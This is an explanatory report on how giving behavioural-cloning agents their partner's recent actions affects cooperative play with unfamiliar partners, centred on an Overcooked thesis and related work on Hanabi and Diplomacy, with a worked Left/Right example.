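# Conditioning imitation agents on a partner's recent actions: effects on play with unfamiliar partners

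## What does it mean for an imitation agent to use its partner's recent actions?

An imitation agent is a program that learns to act by copying recorded human behaviour. In cooperative games, where the players share one score, researchers use imitation agents as teammates for people and as cheap substitutes for people when testing other agents. The designer must decide what information the agent gets before each move. The simplest option is to give it only the current state of the game. Another is to add the players' last few moves, including the partner's, on the reasoning that people remember what their partner has just done and act on it.

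A partner's last few moves may well indicate what the partner will do next. But the agent learns how to interpret those moves from one group of people, and it may later play with a person or program that moves differently. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Improvements in Imitation Learning for Overcooked*, Niemantsverdriet (2023) found that imitation agents with past actions in their input scored considerably worse with unfamiliar kinds of partners. Whether that result holds more widely depends on how the agent receives past actions and how performance is measured.

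### A game, a policy and a clone

The thesis used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built to test coordination in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At each timestep, a cook takes one of six actions: a step in one of four directions, standing still, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The five kitchens include Cramped Room, where the main difficulty is avoiding collisions, and Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

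A two-player cooperative game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and both players' actions, and a reward that both players receive. A policy is the rule a player uses to choose its next action based on its input. If the input is the state s, then π(a | s) is the probability that policy π picks action a. The partner, whether human or program, also has a policy, σ. The agent cannot inspect σ and can only watch what the partner does.

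Behavioural cloning turns imitation into an ordinary classification problem. Researchers record people playing, cut the recordings into pairs of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the human took in it, and adjust a neural network until it gives the recorded actions high probability. The quantity to minimise is the average negative log-probability of the human's action over the N recorded pairs:

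L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss on that pair is about 0.11 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. The formula doesn't include soups or points, so a clone that matches the humans' choices perfectly has the lowest possible loss whether those humans cooked well or badly.

Data for this kind of training can be scarce. After discarding poor or incomplete recordings, Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17 games between two humans for each kitchen. They split each game into two single-player recordings, which gave about 36,000 timesteps per kitchen. To help the network generalise from so little, they reduced the kitchen to 64 numbers, such as the relative positions of the other cook and the nearest onion, the state of the pots, and the direction the player faced. Their clone was a memoryless policy: if the same 64 numbers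 came up twice, it gave the same action probabilities, whatever had happened in between. (The one exception was a hand-written rule that made a clone act at random after three timesteps stuck in one place.)

### What the past can add

A history-conditioned policy, π(a | s, h), takes a history h as input in addition to the current state s. In the simplest case, h lists the last few actions of both players. The partner's past actions are evidence about the partner, such as which way it tends to walk around the kitchen. In the training data, the agent's own past actions are those of the human it is imitating. People tend to continue what they have started, so these actions can predict the next one well for reasons that have little to do with the partner. Experimenters often include both players' actions, so an effect of "history" may come from either player's actions.

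In Overcooked both players can see the whole kitchen. The value of past actions there lies mostly in what they reveal about the players' intentions and habits. Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, give this idea a precise form. They suppose that each partner has a hidden strategy φ, and that the expert in the recordings has already worked out φ from earlier games with that partner. The expert then acts on both the state and the strategy. An agent that meets a new partner does not know φ, but it has a set D of the partner's observed actions, and the policy it should aim for is

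π(a | s, D) = ∫ π_expert(a | s, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Under this formula, the agent considers how the expert would respond to each kind of partner and weights each response by the probability that the present partner is of that kind. The formula relies on Shih and colleagues' assumption that all partners, old and new, are drawn from one fixed distribution of strategies. This assumption matters a good deal for play with unfamiliar partners, because a new partner in their sense is a new individual who may still play much like somebody in the recordings.

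In the card game Hanabi, players can use a partner's past actions to learn about their own cards as well as about the partner. The players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and each player sees everyone's hand except their own. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or rank in a teammate's hand. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) show in *The Hanabi Challenge* that there are too few hints to identify every card, so good players also consider why a teammate chose one hint over another. If a teammate points out a single red card when other hints looked more useful, the red card is probably playable now. Such inferences depend on conventions, which are ways to coordinate that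 work only if both sides follow them.

The third game, Diplomacy, has seven players, who command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. All players write their orders at the same time, and a unit may support another player's unit as well as one of its owner's. In the "no-press" version players may not exchange messages, so they signal through their orders. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, mention support orders as a way to propose an alliance. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, write that cooperation is almost essential for victory, although only one player can ultimately win. The other players are therefore both partners and rivals, and a player who gave a friendly order last turn may attack this turn.

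### Three ways to feed in the past

The most direct method is to add a fixed window of past actions to the agent's input. One of Niemantsverdriet's agents received the actions of both cooks over the previous five timesteps. These ten actions, each with six possible values, increased the input from 96 numbers to 156. A designer can also include entire past states, but adding even one past state roughly doubles the input. Paquette and colleagues used a window for DipNet, their clone of human Diplomacy players. Its input combines the current board with the orders of the previous phase, encoded to show whom each order helped and whom it opposed. They found that the orders of the last movement phase were enough to infer who was currently allied with whom. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, replaced these hand-made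 alliance features with the board at the last movement phase and a learned encoding of every action since. A window is easy to inspect, but it leaves out anything that happened before it.

A recurrent network has no such cut-off. It reads the game one step at a time, updating a list of numbers called a hidden state that it carries forward. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cloned Hanabi players with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, whose input was the player's full history of actions and observations. They point out that such an agent can change its behaviour during a game although its weights stay fixed, because an unexpected move by the partner becomes part of the history behind every later choice. A transformer achieves something similar by keeping past steps available and learning which of them to use. In both cases, the designer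 does not specify what the network should retain about the partner, so finding out requires a separate test. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents* (2025) paired recurrent agents with 46 different partners and trained linear classifiers to predict the partner's properties from the hidden states. The classifiers grew more accurate as an episode went on, so the hidden states were accumulating information about the partner.

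The remaining method models the partner with a separate component, which compresses the history into a summary z, and the policy becomes π(a | s, z). In *NestRL* (2026), z is a vector that represents the agent's uncertainty about its partner's type, and the component that produces it is trained together with the policy. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts partners into clusters, and the partner's cluster makes the agent more likely to take some actions and less likely to take others. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) contrasts its belief module with a recurrent network, which may summarise the partner implicitly. The belief module has its own training targets, including the partner's present and future location when the partner is out of sight.

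A summary variable can also describe the simulated people an agent trains with. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) fits a model that predicts a player's next action from the history and a variable z for that player's style. Drawing different values of z then produces any number of practice partners. Most of these systems learn their final policy by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward. The model of Shih and colleagues is closer to plain cloning because it learns only from recorded games.

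### Prediction and score

How well an agent plays depends on whom it plays with. J(π, σ) denotes the expected total reward when policy π plays with partner σ. In the Overcooked tests of Carroll and colleagues, which lasted 400 timesteps, J is 20 points times the expected number of soups. Diplomacy has no shared score, so there J is the agent's own result against a given set of other players. In this report, generalisation means the value of J with partners whose way of playing is absent from the data.

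Tests with a human proxy, a model of human play that stands in for a person, do not directly measure how an imitation agent plays with unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two, trained a clone on each half, and used one clone as the test partner for other agents. Both halves came from the same pool of players, so each clone is a familiar partner for the other. A self-play agent, which learns by reinforcement with copies of itself, can be a much less familiar partner. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, for example, self-play agents used only the top pot, while humans used both.

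Cloning does not optimise J. It minimises the prediction loss on recorded human games, and on that measure extra input can only help, at least in principle. With unlimited data, the loss of a memoryless policy has two parts. One is the conditional entropy H(A | S), the uncertainty about the human's action A that remains once the state S is known. The other measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from the human's, and it falls to zero when they match. The best achievable loss is therefore H(A | S). If the policy also receives the history, for which the letter H stands inside the brackets, the best achievable loss is H(A | S, H), and

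H(A | S, H) ≤ H(A | S)

because a policy can always ignore an input that is no use to it. The two sides are equal only when the history adds nothing to what the state already reveals about the next action.

The inequality implies nothing about J with a new partner, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at one spot in a ring-shaped kitchen, half of the recorded players turned left and half turned right. They went left whenever their partner had just stepped north and right whenever it had stepped south. The best memoryless policy gives each turn a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. The best history-conditioned policy predicts every turn correctly, for a loss of zero. Now suppose both agents play with a partner who steps north for an unrelated reason and then blocks the way on the left. The history-conditioned agent collides with this partner every time, and the memoryless agent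 half the time. With a partner who behaves like the recorded players, the history-conditioned agent never collides, and the memoryless agent still collides half the time. The losses on the recorded games are the same in both cases, but the memoryless agent scores higher with the first partner and the history-conditioned agent scores higher with the second.

The first of these partners causes a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a policy was trained on and those it receives in use. A clone's own small errors can also cause one by taking the game into situations the humans never reached. A history-conditioned policy has more inputs that can shift, since an ordinary state may follow an unusual history. Two cooks with six actions each can produce about 60 million different sequences over five timesteps, while there are only 36,000 timesteps of data per kitchen. The clone therefore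 has to extrapolate for most possible histories. This does not necessarily cause harm, because most of those sequences would never occur in play and a network can treat similar ones alike.

With so little data, even prediction may not improve, because the inequality concerns the best achievable loss and a real network may overfit the longer input. In practice, prediction often improves. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports that clones of people in a grid-world game predicted human actions more accurately when their input included the past actions of both the person and the AI player. In Diplomacy the gain was small. DipNet predicted 61.3 per cent of individual orders correctly, against 60.3 per cent for a version that saw only the board. Neither figure measures play with a new partner. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation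 Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a pattern from earlier work on single-agent tasks such as driving, in which a longer window of past observations made held-out expert actions easier to predict but the clone earned less reward.

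## What did the Overcooked experiment with past actions find?

Niemantsverdriet wrote his thesis for a bachelor's research project in computer science, supervised by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek. He had little time, since several weeks passed before he could train a first agent and a few more before he could evaluate it. He wanted to know how well an agent could play Overcooked if it learned only by imitating people, and he tried to improve on a standard clone by changing its input, including by adding past actions.

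### Recordings of 76 games

The human data came from Carroll and colleagues, who recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game lasted about 1,200 timesteps, or roughly three minutes. The researchers discarded games in which two players together scored less than about what one could have scored alone. In Cramped Room, the cut-off was 220 points, or 11 soups. They kept 76 games, with the fewest in Forced Coordination.

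In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, each cook can work alone, but the pair does best if the cook on the right supplies the onions and the cook on the left delivers the soup. In Coordination Ring, the cooks cannot easily walk past each other. In Counter Circuit, pairs do better if they discover that passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

Niemantsverdriet followed Carroll and colleagues in training the human proxy on one part of the recordings and his own agents on the other. He also held back 15 per cent of the data for validation. Each agent therefore learned from six to nine games, or about 15,000 recorded actions in a typical kitchen.

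The player did nothing in most of those 15,000 cases. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), 58 per cent of the actions in the dataset are "do nothing", possibly because the game ran too fast for people to react at every timestep. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, also found that players stood still more than half the time. They point out that a model can predict this data quite well by giving "stay" a high probability. One of their comparison models had no information about the game's rewards but came close to a clone on prediction loss, largely because it kept predicting that the player would stay.

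Clones of these players also spend most of their time standing still, and sometimes two of them block each other indefinitely, so Carroll and colleagues added their rule that a stuck clone acts at random. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on the clones' behaviour. Niemantsverdriet kept the rule, while Laidlaw and Dragan trained their clones without it.

Even with the rule, the clones did not always play like people. When Carroll and colleagues paired clones with themselves, most scored about as well as an average human in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones' games with people's in three of the kitchens and found the clones reproduced only part of the range of human play.

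### Six agents and three partners

All of Niemantsverdriet's clones used the same small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. They differed in their input and in the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The baseline's input described the current state in 96 numbers, compared with 64 in the original study. Its training length varied by layout, from 90 epochs on Forced Coordination to 120 on Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring.

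| Agent | Input | Size of input | Added epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Current state, with full information about both cooks | 96 | none |
| BC1 | Current state as it concerns the agent, plus the distance to the partner | 50 | none |
| BC2 | As BC1, plus what the partner is holding | 54 | none |
| BC3 | A reduced current state, plus both cooks' actions over the last five timesteps | 114 | 50% |
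| BC4 | As the baseline, plus both cooks' actions over the last five timesteps | 156 | 100% |
| BC5 | As the baseline, plus the whole previous state and each cook's last action | 204 | 150% |

The thesis describes BC3 as BC1 with past actions added, but that doesn't match BC3's stated input size of 114. BC1's input has 50 numbers and the ten past actions add 60, for a total of 110. Adding 60 to BC2's 54 numbers does give 114, so BC3 probably also received information about what its partner was holding.

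Every agent played 100 games of 400 timesteps with each of three partners in each kitchen. The partners were the human proxy, a self-play agent that had never encountered human play, and a scripted agent that a fellow student, Anton Mihai Cosmin, had written for his own project. The scripted agent carries onions to the pot that already holds the most, or leaves them on a counter for its partner if the pot is too far away. When a soup is ready, the agent goes to collect it unless its partner is clearly closer.

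### Lower scores for the agents with past actions

BC1 and BC2 played about as well as the baseline. Their average scores were rarely more than one or two standard errors from the baseline's, and BC2 scored slightly but consistently higher than BC1. Removing nearly half of the input, most of it information about the partner, had little effect on the scores.

Adding five timesteps of past actions lowered the scores. BC3 and BC4 both did markedly worse than the baseline with the self-play agent and the scripted agent. BC3 also did worse with the third partner, the human proxy. BC5, which received only one past action per cook but also the whole previous state, came close to the baseline but did not improve on it. Niemantsverdriet concludes on the project's poster that past actions hurt performance, "especially with unfamiliar agents".

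He published the scores only as bar charts and reported no significance tests, so the directions of these differences are more certain than their sizes. Even exact sizes would be hard to compare across kitchens, because the baseline already delivered so few soups in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit that scores there could not drop much further.

### Two explanations

Niemantsverdriet's main explanation is that the history-conditioned agents had learned to rely on the habits of human partners. The other cook in the recordings was always a person, and the network learned which response usually followed that person's recent moves. A self-play agent or a script may pursue the same goal through different moves, which the agent then misinterprets. He writes that past actions make the agents "too specialized in working together with specific playstyles".

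His other explanation is a lack of data. The amount of data needed for a reliable result often grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. With a few games per kitchen, a network with many inputs may find accidental patterns that it can't distinguish from real ones.

Input size alone cannot explain the results. Of the three agents with historical data, BC5 had by far the largest input and did best, while BC3 had the smallest and did worst. With the layer sizes in the thesis, BC3's network had about 11,900 adjustable weights, barely more than the baseline's 10,800. BC5's had about 17,700, more than the number of recorded actions it learned from.

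A shortage of data could still be part of the cause, because some inputs vary more than others. A kitchen changes very little in one timestep, so the previous state given to BC5 mostly repeated the current one. BC5's two past actions have only 36 possible combinations, while the ten given to BC3 and BC4 have about 60 million. If so, the problem is the variety of action sequences rather than the length of the input. The thesis includes no direct check of this, such as prediction losses on the validation data. Those losses would also have tested Niemantsverdriet's suggestion that the last few actions add little useful information for choosing the next one. Low scores don't establish this, because past actions could improve prediction without improving play.

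Partner unfamiliarity explains BC4's results better than BC3's. If it were the only cause, the history-conditioned agents should have matched the baseline when paired with the human proxy, which had learned from the same pool of players. BC3 did not, so something else must have contributed to its losses, at least in that pairing. The experiment does not rule out several possible causes.

One possible explanation is that the proxy was less familiar than it seems. It was a memoryless policy, which can choose each action as often as people do in a given state and still produce sequences of actions that no person would. Suppose that people at a certain spot tend to stand still for several timesteps and then walk off without stopping. A memoryless clone learns only that they stay about half the time, so it decides afresh at every timestep and keeps stopping and starting. A partner that sees only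 the current state cannot detect this. To an agent that sees the past five actions, the proxy's behaviour could look quite different from that of the people in the recordings.

The rule for stuck agents may have added to the problem. Both the proxy and the agent act at random after three timesteps in one place, and each random action presumably stays in the agent's window for the next five timesteps. The people in the recordings did not follow this rule. A random action affects the baseline only through the state it leads to, while BC3 and BC4 also take the action itself as input when choosing what to do next.

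The proxy may also have played worse because of its partner. The score measures the pair's joint performance, and a clone copes badly with situations that the humans it imitates never met. Shih and colleagues tested adaptive agents with partners cloned from the same dataset and got generally poor scores, which they attributed to the partners' difficulties in novel states. If BC3 moved oddly, it could have led the proxy into such states, and the proxy's mistakes would then account for some of the missing soups.

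### Changes that came along with the past actions

BC3, BC4 and BC5 all received the past actions of both cooks. No agent received only its partner's actions, so the experiment does not show that the partner's actions caused the harm. The agent's own actions could have caused it through the copycat problem, in which a clone repeats its last action because doing so usually matched what the player did next in the recordings. This is a realistic possibility because the players stood still 58 per cent of the time.

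Niemantsverdriet also trained the models with larger inputs for more epochs to compensate for their size. In Cramped Room, the baseline trained for 100 epochs, BC3 for 150, BC4 for 200 and BC5 for 250. Longer training on a small dataset gives a network more opportunity to memorise it, which is why he used fewer epochs in kitchens with less data. The baseline and BC4 therefore differ in both input and training length.

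Longer training probably didn't cause most of the decline in performance, since BC5 had the largest increase in epochs and declined least. Laidlaw and Dragan trained their own memoryless clones for 500 epochs on Cramped Room, 250 on Coordination Ring and 150 on Forced Coordination, stopping when the clones scored best with copies of themselves. They also lowered the learning rate whenever progress stalled, which makes long training less risky, but their figures still suggest that 150 or 200 epochs need not make a clone of these players perform badly.

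### One agent for each design

A network starts training from random weights, so two runs with the same data and settings produce different agents. Niemantsverdriet trained five baseline agents and five human proxies per kitchen, then picked one of each so that the proxy was slightly better than the baseline. Carroll and colleagues had chosen theirs the same way, reasoning that a clone usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates. The thesis mentions no repeated runs for BC1 to BC5.

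This affects the meaning of the error bars. The score of an agent in a single game can be written as

Y = μ + r + g

where μ is the average score for the design, r is the luck of the training run and g is the luck of the individual game. If the two kinds of luck have variances σ_r² and σ_g², the average over 100 games with one agent has the variance

σ_r² + σ_g²/100

The error bars in the thesis come from the variation between games, so they reflect only σ_g²/100. More games would shrink them but would not change σ_r², the variance between training runs, which can be estimated only with more runs. This variance was probably not negligible, since picking a proxy slightly better than the baseline makes sense only if runs differ in how well they play.

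Testing in five kitchens makes it somewhat less likely that an unlucky training run explains the result, because each kitchen needed its own agent and so each design was trained at least five times. If past actions made no difference and each run were equally likely to score above or below the baseline, BC3 would score below it in all five kitchens one time in 32. Niemantsverdriet writes that BC3 did much worse "in every test", which may not mean in every kitchen. Results with different partners in the same kitchen aren't separate evidence here, since the same trained agent produced them.

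The thesis also tests a narrow range of unfamiliar partners. It uses one script and describes a single kind of self-play training, yet self-play agents trained in the same way can end up with different conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a population of self-play agents and compared what they did in Counter Circuit when holding an onion just below a pot. Some preferred to move left, and others up towards the pot. Carroll and colleagues had noticed that self-play agents in Coordination Ring usually expect traffic to go either clockwise or anticlockwise for a given part of the task, and keep colliding with people who go the other way. A history-conditioned clone might therefore do badly with a clockwise partner but tolerably with an anticlockwise one.

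### Partners with little to reveal

The test partners made little use of past events when choosing their actions. The human proxy and the self-play agent acted on the current state, apart from the proxy's rule for getting unstuck, and the script, as Niemantsverdriet describes it, also responds to the current state. A partner's past actions can help an agent work out how such a partner plays, but once the agent knows this, they don't help it predict the partner's next action any better than the current state alone. BC3 and BC4 had learned only from human pairs, so even if they recognised a self-play partner, they would have had no examples of how to respond to it. The experiment was therefore better suited to detecting the harms of using past actions than the benefits.

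Human partners might have given a different result. People keep some habits throughout a game, but they also adjust to their partner. Carroll and colleagues saw players in Cramped Room learn which way a stubborn agent would carry its soup and stay out of its path. Niemantsverdriet did not test his agents with people, which he lists as a limitation of his work. Other researchers use both cloned proxies and human tests. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* describes games with real players as the gold standard, and Zhang and colleagues tested their agents with a cloned proxy and then with 73 people.

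The closest comparison comes from Laidlaw and Dragan, who used the same recordings for a different purpose. They start from the observation that people's mistakes are consistent. Someone who walks the long way round a counter once will probably do so again, which a model that looks only at the current state cannot anticipate. So instead of predicting actions one at a time, they assume that a person adopts a whole policy π with a probability that rises with its expected reward J(π):

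p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

The parameter β sets how strongly people are assumed to favour high-scoring policies. Each observed action makes some policies more likely and others less, and the method predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible. Without training on human recordings, it predicted the actions of real Overcooked players nearly as well as a clone did.

Laidlaw and Dragan then trained agents by reinforcement learning to cooperate with simulated partners drawn from this distribution. Some agents saw only the current state, and others also received a summary of the partner's earlier actions from a recurrent network. They tested both kinds with a human proxy trained by behavior cloning in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. To their surprise, memory made little difference to the scores. They suggest that agents with memory may be harder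 to train. The proxy also had no memory, which could be another reason.

Unlike BC3 and BC4, these agents learned from reward instead of imitation, trained with many simulated partners, and received their partner's past actions as input but not their own. The result therefore doesn't contradict the thesis, but it does show that an Overcooked agent can take a partner's past actions as input without scoring much lower with a cloned human proxy.

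Imitation agents trained on the same small dataset can also make some use of their partner's behaviour. Shih and colleagues trained on 39 pairs of players across the five kitchens and tested on the other 37. Their method lets the imitation policy vary with the partner's inferred strategy in only a few dimensions. They report that it predicted well which actions would complement a new partner. However, those partners came from the same pool of people, and predicting recorded actions is an easier test than playing a full game with a script or a self-play agent.

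No published replication of the thesis seems to exist, although Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on cooperation with new partners in Overcooked. Niemantsverdriet put his code online, and repeating each condition with many training runs would take little compute because the networks are small. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which version of the game they have. Laidlaw and Dragan note that soup used to start cooking by itself once the pot was full, but in later versions a player must start it with the "interact" action. They had to insert that action into the old recordings, and in an experiment on past actions the insertions would become part of the agent's input.

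## When do a partner's past actions inform, and when do they mislead?

An agent could learn little from the past actions of Niemantsverdriet's test partners, but people have habits that can last a whole game. An agent benefits from such a habit only if it recognises the habit within a few moves and knows how to respond. Researchers often describe this recognition as Bayesian inference, which Laidlaw and Dragan used to predict the actions of Overcooked players.

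### Inferring a partner's type

Suppose that each partner has a hidden type, z, that determines how it plays. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, allow a type to be any program that takes the game so far and returns a probability for each possible action, so even a partner who learns during the game can count as a type. The agent starts with a prior probability P(z) for each type. If the partner then takes the actions b₁, b₂ and so on, Bayes' rule gives

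P(z | h) = P(z) ∏ₖ σ_z(bₖ | hₖ) / Σ_z′ P(z′) ∏ₖ σ_z′(bₖ | hₖ)

where σ_z(bₖ | hₖ) is the probability that a partner of type z takes action bₖ after the history hₖ.

A behavioural clone has no list of types, but with enough data it acts as if it had one. If the people in the recordings knew what type of partner they had, the clone that predicts them best is

π(a | s, h) = Σ_z P(z | h) π_human(a | s, z)

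This is the earlier formula for hidden strategies, written as a sum over a finite number of types. The clone's prior for a type is that type's share of the recordings. Some systems keep an explicit library of strategies instead. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes MESH, which learns strategies from clusters of human games and combines them according to how well each explains the partner's recent actions.

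Albrecht and colleagues extend a result from game theory to show when this kind of inference works. If the partner keeps one type throughout, and the agent gave that type a prior above zero, the agent's predictions of the partner's future play eventually become arbitrarily accurate. The agent may still not know the type. For example, two types may respond to a betrayal by refusing to cooperate ever again, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once a partner has started refusing, both types would play the same way from then on, so the agent can't learn from later moves which type the partner is.

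The guarantee no longer holds if the partner's true type is missing from the agent's set. The weights P(z | h) always add up to 1 over the types in the set, so they leave no probability for a type outside it. The agent may become almost certain of a type merely because the others fit even worse.

The formula can also become undefined. In an example by Albrecht and colleagues, one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner switches between them at random. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has given zero probability to one of them, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Adding the probabilities of the moves instead of multiplying them solves this problem but causes others. For example, if the partner always plays A and the alternative type picks A or B with equal probability, the sum gives the true type a weight of only two thirds, however long the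 game lasts.

A neural network returns action probabilities for any history, so it never has to divide by zero, which can be an advantage. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that an agent that tracks exact beliefs in Hanabi may rule out every hand after its partner departs slightly from the expected policy. A learned belief model often copes with such departures.

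### A game of Left and Right

The benefit and the harm can be calculated in a small invented game. Two players each choose Left or Right in every round and score a point if they match. Half of the recorded pairs have a convention of choosing Left and half of choosing Right, but each player independently chooses the other side by mistake 10 per cent of the time. A pair matches if both players follow their convention or both make a mistake, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

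A memoryless clone sees the same state in every round. People chose Left half the time across all the recordings, so the clone also chooses Left half the time and matches any partner in half the rounds on average.

Now consider a clone that also sees its partner's last action. If that action was Left, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a left-keeping pair at

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

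The person the clone imitates plays Left with probability 0.9 in a left-keeping pair and 0.1 in a right-keeping pair. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the clone repeats its partner's last action with probability 0.82.

Suppose this clone plays with a familiar partner who keeps left. The partner's last action was Left with probability 0.9, so the clone plays Left with probability 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. The partner's next action is Left with probability 0.9, whatever its last one was. The clone and the partner therefore match with probability 0.756 × 0.9 + 0.244 × 0.1, or about 0.70.

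With five past actions, a single slip matters much less. Each Left multiplies the odds that the pair keeps left by nine, and each Right divides them by nine. Four Lefts and one Right therefore give odds of 9³, or 729 to 1. A clone with this window matches a familiar partner about 81% of the time, almost as often as two people match each other.

| Partner | Memoryless clone | Clone that sees the last action | Clone that sees the last five |
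|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Always plays Left | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Plays at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alternates | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Only the familiar partner plays like the people in the recordings. Past actions help the clone even more with a partner who always plays Left, although nobody in the recordings did this, because everyone slipped now and then. With a partner who alternates, past actions make the clone play much worse than it would with no memory.

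The longer window does not help with the alternating partner. In any five alternating moves, the side that appears three times is the side of the last move, so the clone predicts that side again. If the clone were given the whole game, the evidence for the two sides would cancel out after every even number of rounds, and it would match 0.34 of the time on average. It would never infer the alternation, because nobody in the recordings alternated.

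The benefit depends on how often the partner repeats itself. If it repeats its last action with probability q, the clone that sees one action matches it with probability

0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.18 + 0.64q

This is above one half only if q is above one half. For a familiar partner, q is 0.82. History therefore helps with a new partner only if that partner's past actions predict its next ones as they did in the data. The new partner can differ from the recorded players in every other way.

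Acting more decisively on the same evidence gains more when a partner's past moves predict the next one and loses more when they don't. The planning method that Albrecht and colleagues analyse picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which here means always copying the partner's last move. An agent that did so would match a familiar partner 82% of the time, always match a partner who only plays Left, and never match one who alternates.

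A memoryless clone of the recorded players is equivalent to the partner who plays at random. A researcher who used this clone as a human proxy would find that past actions made no difference, even though they raise the matching rate from 0.50 to 0.70 or more with the recorded players. Two copies of the clone that sees one past action also match only half the time, because each follows the other's last move and neither stays on one side.

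### What a hint means in Hanabi

Unlike moves in the Left/Right game, hints in Hanabi can carry a second meaning that depends on convention. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a convention in which a hint about green cards also means that the rightmost card is playable. Another group could use a hint about yellow cards to mean the same thing. A player from one group would then misread hints from the other.

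Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, estimated how far people's results differ from those expected from the literal content of hints. For each card played, they counted the hands consistent with the hints and the visible cards, and calculated how likely the card was to fail. If three of eight equally likely possibilities were playable, the probability of failure was 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

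In 425 games between people on hanab.live, literal content predicted that 31.4 per cent of plays would fail, but only 5.3 per cent did. In an older collection of games between people and AI partners, it predicted that 39.1 per cent of the people's plays would fail, and 22.7 per cent did. The gap was about 26 percentage points with human partners and 16 with AI partners.

The difference was greatest for cards that no hint had pointed to. When people played such cards with human partners, the predicted failure rate was 68.5 per cent, but only 22.3 per cent of the plays failed. With AI partners, the predicted rate was 72.2 per cent and the actual rate was 84.3 per cent. This fits the idea that people drew inferences from their partner's behaviour that were right with other people but wrong with the AIs.

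Fukushima and colleagues warn that the sign of the gap does not prove how anyone reasoned. The two sets of games also involved different people. The hanab.live community publishes a system of conventions, while two participants made more than half of the human plays in the games with AI partners. A simpler explanation for the failures is that a partner who usually points out playable cards leaves the unplayable ones without hints. Bard and colleagues note that, under a convention, the absence of a signal also carries information. Simulated pairs of AI agents also failed 13 percentage points more often than predicted when they played cards without hints.

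Comparing the three AI partners avoids some of these problems. The literal risk of the cards people played was similar with each partner, at 38 to 41 per cent. But people failed 14.4 per cent of the time with Full, an agent that chooses hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer, which doesn't reason about intentions. This difference remained among participants who had played with both.

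### Interpreting every partner in the same way

One way to handle unknown conventions is to avoid relying on them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, without human data, to train agents that interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed, known policy had produced them, whoever the partner is.

The method starts with a policy π₀, usually one that picks legal moves at random, and derives a new policy π₁ from it. To choose an action after history h, the agent first works out which complete game situations x, including the cards it cannot see, are likely if π₀ made all the past moves. It then values each action a as

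Q(a | h) = E[r(x, a) + V(x′)], with x drawn from P(x | h, π₀)

where r is the immediate reward, x′ is the situation after the action, and V is the total reward that follows if everyone uses π₁ from then on. The policy π₁ gives the highest probability to the action with the highest Q.

If π₀ is random, a hint about a green card means only that the card is green, because a random player's choice of hint reveals almost nothing about which cards are useful. The agent still learns to give useful hints, since it assumes its partner will act sensibly on their literal content. The method treats past and future actions differently because an agent that expected its partner to play randomly in the future too would have no reason to tell that partner anything.

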